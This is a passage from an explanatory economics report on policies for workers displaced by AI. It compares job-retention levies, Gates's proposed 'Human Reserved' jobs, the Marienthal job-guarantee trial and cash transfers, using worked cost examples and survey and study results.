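Distrust could weaken any of these rules. In a survey of 2,064 adults in May 2026, CBS News (2026) found that 78% thought AI companies were trying to replace human workers, and 67% doubted that government policy would make sure people used AI appropriately. Democrats were much more doubtful than Republicans (80% compared with 47%), which may partly reflect who was president. People have little reason to feel safer when a law passes if they expect firms to cheat and the government to let them. They might change their minds if they saw companies pay the charge or keep their staff.

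A rule could also outlast the problem it was meant to solve. The container royalty has survived since 1960, probably because few shoppers know it slightly raises the cost of imported goods. The train crew laws were easier to attack because people could see the extra workers. Legislators could set an end date or apply the rule only while unemployment is high, much as Casar's bill raises its tax rates when unemployment passes 5%. But workers who expected the protection to end soon would have less reason to stop opposing AI.

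## Would the rule still work if AI could do most jobs?

In most of the examples so far, a firm that automates a job has other work for people, even if that work is not quite worth the wage. If AI did most work better and more cheaply than people, many firms would have no such work. A job obligation could still put people on payrolls, but it would mainly be a way of handing out income. It would cost more than giving people cash, and the extra cost would be worthwhile only if the jobs did some good in themselves.

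### A job with nothing to do

The clerk costs an insurer $60,000 a year, and the AI costs $15,000. Suppose the AI now also earns the insurer $100,000 a year by settling claims faster and catching more fraud, while a new employee would produce nothing of value. In the earlier model's symbols, w = $60,000, c = $15,000, F = $5,000, g = $100,000 and v = 0.

Before any levy, the firm gains g + w − c, or $145,000 a year, by automating. Hiring someone costs it w − v + F, or $65,000.

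| Levy | What the firm does | Yearly gain from automating |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Automates and pays | $95,000 |
| $70,000 | Automates and employs someone with nothing to do | $80,000 |
| $200,000 | Automates and employs someone with nothing to do | $80,000 |

No levy would keep the clerk in the old job, because the firm can always avoid the levy by spending $65,000 and still be better off. Accepting lower pay wouldn't get the clerk the job back either. The AI brings in an extra $85,000 a year after its own cost, so the firm would choose it even if the clerk worked for free.

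At a levy of $70,000, the firm spends $65,000 so that one person gets $60,000. (For simplicity, this treats the whole cost of employing someone as that person's income.) If the government instead collected $60,000 from the firm and gave it to that person, the firm would save $5,000 and the person would not have to work.

The obligation also lets the firm choose who gets the money, and managers might choose their relatives. *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), a brief by the economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner published by Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, argues that benefits tied to employment weaken workers' position, because workers who fall out with their employer lose the benefit along with the job. Someone hired only to meet the obligation would be in an especially weak position, since the firm could replace them with anyone else who counted towards it.

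If AI also pushed down wages, the rule would be easier to meet but would help people less. Legislators could require higher pay, but they would then in effect be setting the size of a welfare benefit.

In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, Korinek and Juelfs (2022) study an economy in which machines replace people and drive down wages. They find that society should phase out work, starting with the people who produce least and like their jobs least. An obligation to create jobs would do the opposite by keeping people in jobs where they produce nothing. Korinek and Juelfs expect that preventing mass poverty would require a basic income or widely shared ownership of capital. They see a case for encouraging work if it creates friendships or political stability, or if people underestimate how much it benefits them. But they suspect that in the long run society would do better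 to provide those benefits in other ways.

### Where people would still have useful work

This all depends on v being zero. If policyholders would pay a total of $30,000 a year more to deal with a person, the net cost of hiring one falls to $35,000, and a $50,000 levy leads the insurer to create a job that policyholders value. If they would pay more than $65,000, the insurer hires without any rule.

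People do object to machines in some jobs, but not in most. In a survey described in Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 American adults about a sample of 940 occupations. Respondents supported automating 30% of the occupations with the AI of the time, and 58% if AI could do the job better and more cheaply. They opposed automating a small group of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, however good the AI was. They were willing to see others replaced, including clerks. The survey measured opinions, not spending, so someone who disapproves of an AI therapist might still use one that costs a tenth as much as a human.

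AI may also be unable to do some work. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, scored 19,000 work tasks for exposure to AI automation, using Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with things people find easy, such as moving around a cluttered room. Management and science were the most exposed, and maintenance, agriculture and construction the least. Better-paid occupations tended to be more exposed.

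A rule that makes the automating firm do the hiring would work poorly here, because an insurer, for example, has little use for farm workers or roofers. A tax that paid for jobs elsewhere could put people where they were still useful. Manual jobs like these may also be safe from automation only temporarily. Bill Gates expects robots to start competing for some construction and hospitality work by the end of the decade.

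There is strong historical evidence that new tasks create jobs. *New Frontiers*, by David Autor, Caroline Chin and colleagues (2024), estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 were in kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940. But those jobs went to people because no machine could do them. Gates points out in *Guest essay* that the move from farms to offices took several generations and created work that needed human thought, which AI can now replace. If AI could learn a new task as quickly as a person, new tasks would increase output without adding many jobs.

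### Gates's "Human Reserved" jobs

In August 2026, Gates proposed that governments set aside some work for people even if machines can do it. He calls such work "Human Reserved", by analogy with nature reserves, where a society could build but chooses not to. The rule would apply to a type of work rather than to a firm's headcount, so an AI-native firm would have to follow it too.

Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* reports that Gates named childcare and jury service as work people are clearly better suited to. In his essay, Gates imagines a robot telling a patient that they have an incurable disease, which he thinks it could do but shouldn't. The idea came partly from the people who looked after his father, who had Alzheimer's disease. According to ThePrint's *Bill Gates wants job reservation for humans in the AI era* (2026), AI could assist in education and mental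 health care, with a person in charge.

Some jobs would be reserved permanently. Others would be protected temporarily because their workers could not easily change careers, and AI would enter those occupations over years or decades. Gates gives the example of a 55-year-old construction worker who is told to move to elder care. One way to phase in robots would be to let them fill only the posts of people who retire. If 4% of construction workers retired each year, robots could take about a third of the posts within ten years. That would protect the 55-year-old but shut out school-leavers, and Gates expects entry-level and mid-level jobs to be the most at risk.

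Gates told Axios that "in a very extreme form" 40% of jobs could initially be reserved, and that this was as high as he could get. The occupations that Friis and Riley's respondents ruled out fall far short of that share, since clergy, childcare workers and therapists probably hold no more than a few percent of American jobs. Health care, education and construction together employ only somewhat more than a quarter of American workers, even counting those industries' accountants and receptionists.

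GeekWire reports that Gates has considered shorter workdays and earlier retirement as ways to reach 40%. If reserved work made up 28% of jobs, cutting its working week from 40 hours to 28 and hiring people to cover the remaining hours would raise the share to 40%. But the workers would either lose 30% of their pay or cost 43% more per hour, which patients, parents and taxpayers would have to pay.

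Gates has not settled who would decide which jobs to reserve, or how to stop firms from cheating. TechRepublic's *Bill Gates Says Some Jobs Should Be Off-Limits to AI* (2026) suggests that governments, independent regulators, companies or consumers could draw the line. Cheating would be hard to hide in a nursery, where parents can see who is looking after their children. Many American states already limit the number of children per carer, and inspectors can check by counting. Cheating would be much easier to hide in work that customers never see, such as marking essays or reviewing loan applications. The mixed jobs would also need limits, because otherwise one therapist could be nominally in charge of 500 conversations conducted by an AI.

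Foreign competition creates a similar divide. Parents need childcare near home, but a bank can buy loan reviews from a country that lets AI do them. Reserved jobs are therefore most practical in care and teaching, where many people want a human anyway, and least practical in the office work that AI is likely to replace first.

### What a job provides besides income

Paying people to work when a machine could do the job makes more sense if they need the work as well as the money. *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023) argues that the choice between a basic income and guaranteed jobs depends heavily on whether anything else can replace work as a source of meaning.

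The best evidence from a rich country comes from Marienthal, part of the Austrian municipality of Gramatneusiedl. In the early 1930s, after Marienthal's only large factory closed, the sociologist Marie Jahoda and colleagues found that people there had lost their wages, their sense of purpose and their sense of time. From October 2020 to March 2024, the public employment service offered a job to every resident who had been out of work for at least nine months.

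Participants had about eight weeks of training and then took a subsidised job with an ordinary employer or joined a new social enterprise, whose work included carpentry, tailoring, gardening and renovation. One man who had sent more than 600 job applications in three years went to work on an archive of Marienthal's history. Pay was at least the minimum for the occupation, about €1,500 a month in 2020. People could refuse a job without losing their benefits, but nobody refused one.

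Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, matched the first 62 participants in pairs and randomly chose one of each pair to start four months earlier. They then compared the two groups before the later one began work:

| Measure | Early group | Later group |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €1,280 | €888 |
| Benefits of work, such as activity and recognition (0 to 1) | 0.68 | 0.57 |
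| Well-being (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Freedom from symptoms of depression (0 to 1) | 0.69 | 0.64 |

The differences in the first three rows are statistically significant, but the last is not. The effect of having a job may have been about twice as large as the effect of being offered one, because the offer raised the share of time the early group spent working by only about 50 percentage points.

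A year later, the economists still found gains in income and in the benefits of work when they compared participants with unemployed people in similar towns. That comparison is weaker because only about a third of the people they approached in those towns answered the survey.

The programme did not seem to take jobs from other residents. If every guaranteed job had displaced an ordinary one, short-term unemployment would have risen by about half, but Kasy and Lehner found no such rise. Over three and a half years, participants averaged 771 days in work, compared with 216 for similar people elsewhere. Most of the difference was subsidised work, but participants also spent 29 more days in unsubsidised jobs. A national programme with a million gardeners and carpenters would be much more likely to compete with private firms.

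INET Oxford's *Marienthal job guarantee policy briefing* forecast a cost of €29,841 per person a year, about the same as a year's unemployment, but the programme raised public spending on participants by 28%. The later brief from Economics for Inclusive Prosperity puts the net cost at about €220 per participant a month and the gain in income at €153. The programme's other benefits would therefore have to be worth at least €67 a month for it to beat a cash payment of the same cost.

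The Austrian study can't show whether they were, because it had no group that received the same money without a job. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues included such a group in an experiment in Bangladesh, reported in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022). They randomly divided 745 Rohingya refugees into three groups. One was paid to record what their neighbours were doing, about three days a week for two months. Another got the same money for answering a weekly survey, and the third got only a small fee for the survey. Work improved mental health about four times as much as cash, whose effect was too small to distinguish from zero. When the jobs ended, 69% of the workers were willing to do another week without pay.

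The refugees had no legal right to work and typically spent about eight hours a day napping or sitting idle, so a job may have meant more to them than it would to a laid-off claims handler with hobbies and savings. Hussam and colleagues warn against applying the results to other settings.

Cash alone did much more in a German randomised trial that Economics for Inclusive Prosperity describes. People who received €1,200 a month for three years had better mental health, more purpose in life and greater life satisfaction, and worked about as much as before. Several North American trials found weaker effects on mental health or none. Kasy and Lehner conclude that jobs suit the long-term unemployed, who often lack structure and company, while cash suits a wider population.

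If most people were out of work, being unemployed might carry less shame. Andrew Clark found in 2003, using British survey data, that unemployment hurt people less when more of those around them were unemployed. But most people in Marienthal lost their jobs at the same time in the 1930s, and they became apathetic. They were also very poor, so their experience doesn't show how unemployed people in a town with a generous basic income would fare.

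None of these studies tested a job with nothing to do. Interviews with the Austrian participants suggested that the benefits depended on purposeful work. Hussam and colleagues found little evidence that the community purpose of the refugees' task mattered, and more evidence that having a job made people feel valuable to their families. An idle post at an insurer might provide some of that feeling, at least until the family learned that the job involved no work.

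### Three ways to spend the same money

Suppose AI has displaced a million people, and a government can make companies spend $65 billion a year on them. Each person is to receive $60,000. A public job costs another $20,000 for supervision, training and materials, and produces services worth $30,000. The cost of sending cash is small enough to ignore.

| Use of the $65 billion | Cost per person | People supported | Value of services |
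|---|---|---|---|
| Firms must employ people they don't need | $65,000 | 1,000,000 | None |
| A tax on AI pays for public jobs | $80,000 | 812,500 | $24.4 billion |
| A tax on AI pays for cash | $60,000 | 1,000,000, with $5 billion left over | None |
| A tax on AI pays for 250,000 public jobs and 750,000 cash payments | $65,000 on average | 1,000,000 | $7.5 billion |

The job obligation is the worst option unless people value having an employer for its own sake. The mixture of jobs and cash supports as many people for the same money and also produces useful services. Since the job and the cash pay the same, only people who wanted to work would take the job, and most of the refugees apparently would.

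Public jobs look better than cash here because the services are worth more than the extra $20,000 they cost. But if AI and robots could provide the same services for $5,000, a public job would save the government only $5,000, and its benefits to the worker or the community would have to justify the other $15,000. As machines improved, programmes like the one in Representative Casar's bill would therefore need to concentrate on work that people want other people to do, such as care.

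The usual objection to cash payments is that people stop working and pay less tax. In the German trial, this cost the state about €90 a month per person, or 7.5% of the payment. The objection would matter less if employers had little use for the work people gave up.

### Who pays when few firms employ many people

A headcount floor protects fewer people each year if old firms close and AI-native firms replace them. Legislators could instead place the duty on AI companies. But if ten companies supplied most of the AI and had to employ the million displaced people, each would have 100,000 extra staff and no work for most of them. The companies would probably pay charities and cities to hire them, and a government could fund those jobs directly with a tax.

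Faivre and Cen list three possible taxpayers: the companies that develop AI, the firms that use it and the owners of data centres. The choice matters a lot when AI is cheap. In the example, the AI that replaces a million clerks sells for $15 billion a year. A 3% tax on those sales would raise $450 million, less than 1% of the $65 billion. Raising the full amount would take a 433% tax. The firms that use the AI gain $145 billion, so they could afford to pay the $65 billion. But if competition made them pass their gains on to customers through lower prices, their profits would shrink and a tax on consumption might be needed instead.

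An AI company with few rivals could keep more of the gains by raising its prices. In Wossnig's simulated economy, profits from owning AI technology started at about an eighth of national output. They rose to a quarter when AI companies gained pricing power and AI took over whole jobs, and to nearly half in the most extreme case.

A levy on local firms could recover some of these profits even if the AI company is based abroad. Suppose a foreign company charged the insurer $150,000 a year for the AI instead of $15,000. The insurer would then gain only $10,000 by automating, so with a $50,000 levy it would keep the clerk unless the foreign company cut its price to below $110,000. The foreign company would still make a large profit at that price, so it would probably agree, and so bear most of the levy. The government would have $50,000 to spend on public jobs or cash payments, without the insurer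 having to hire anyone.
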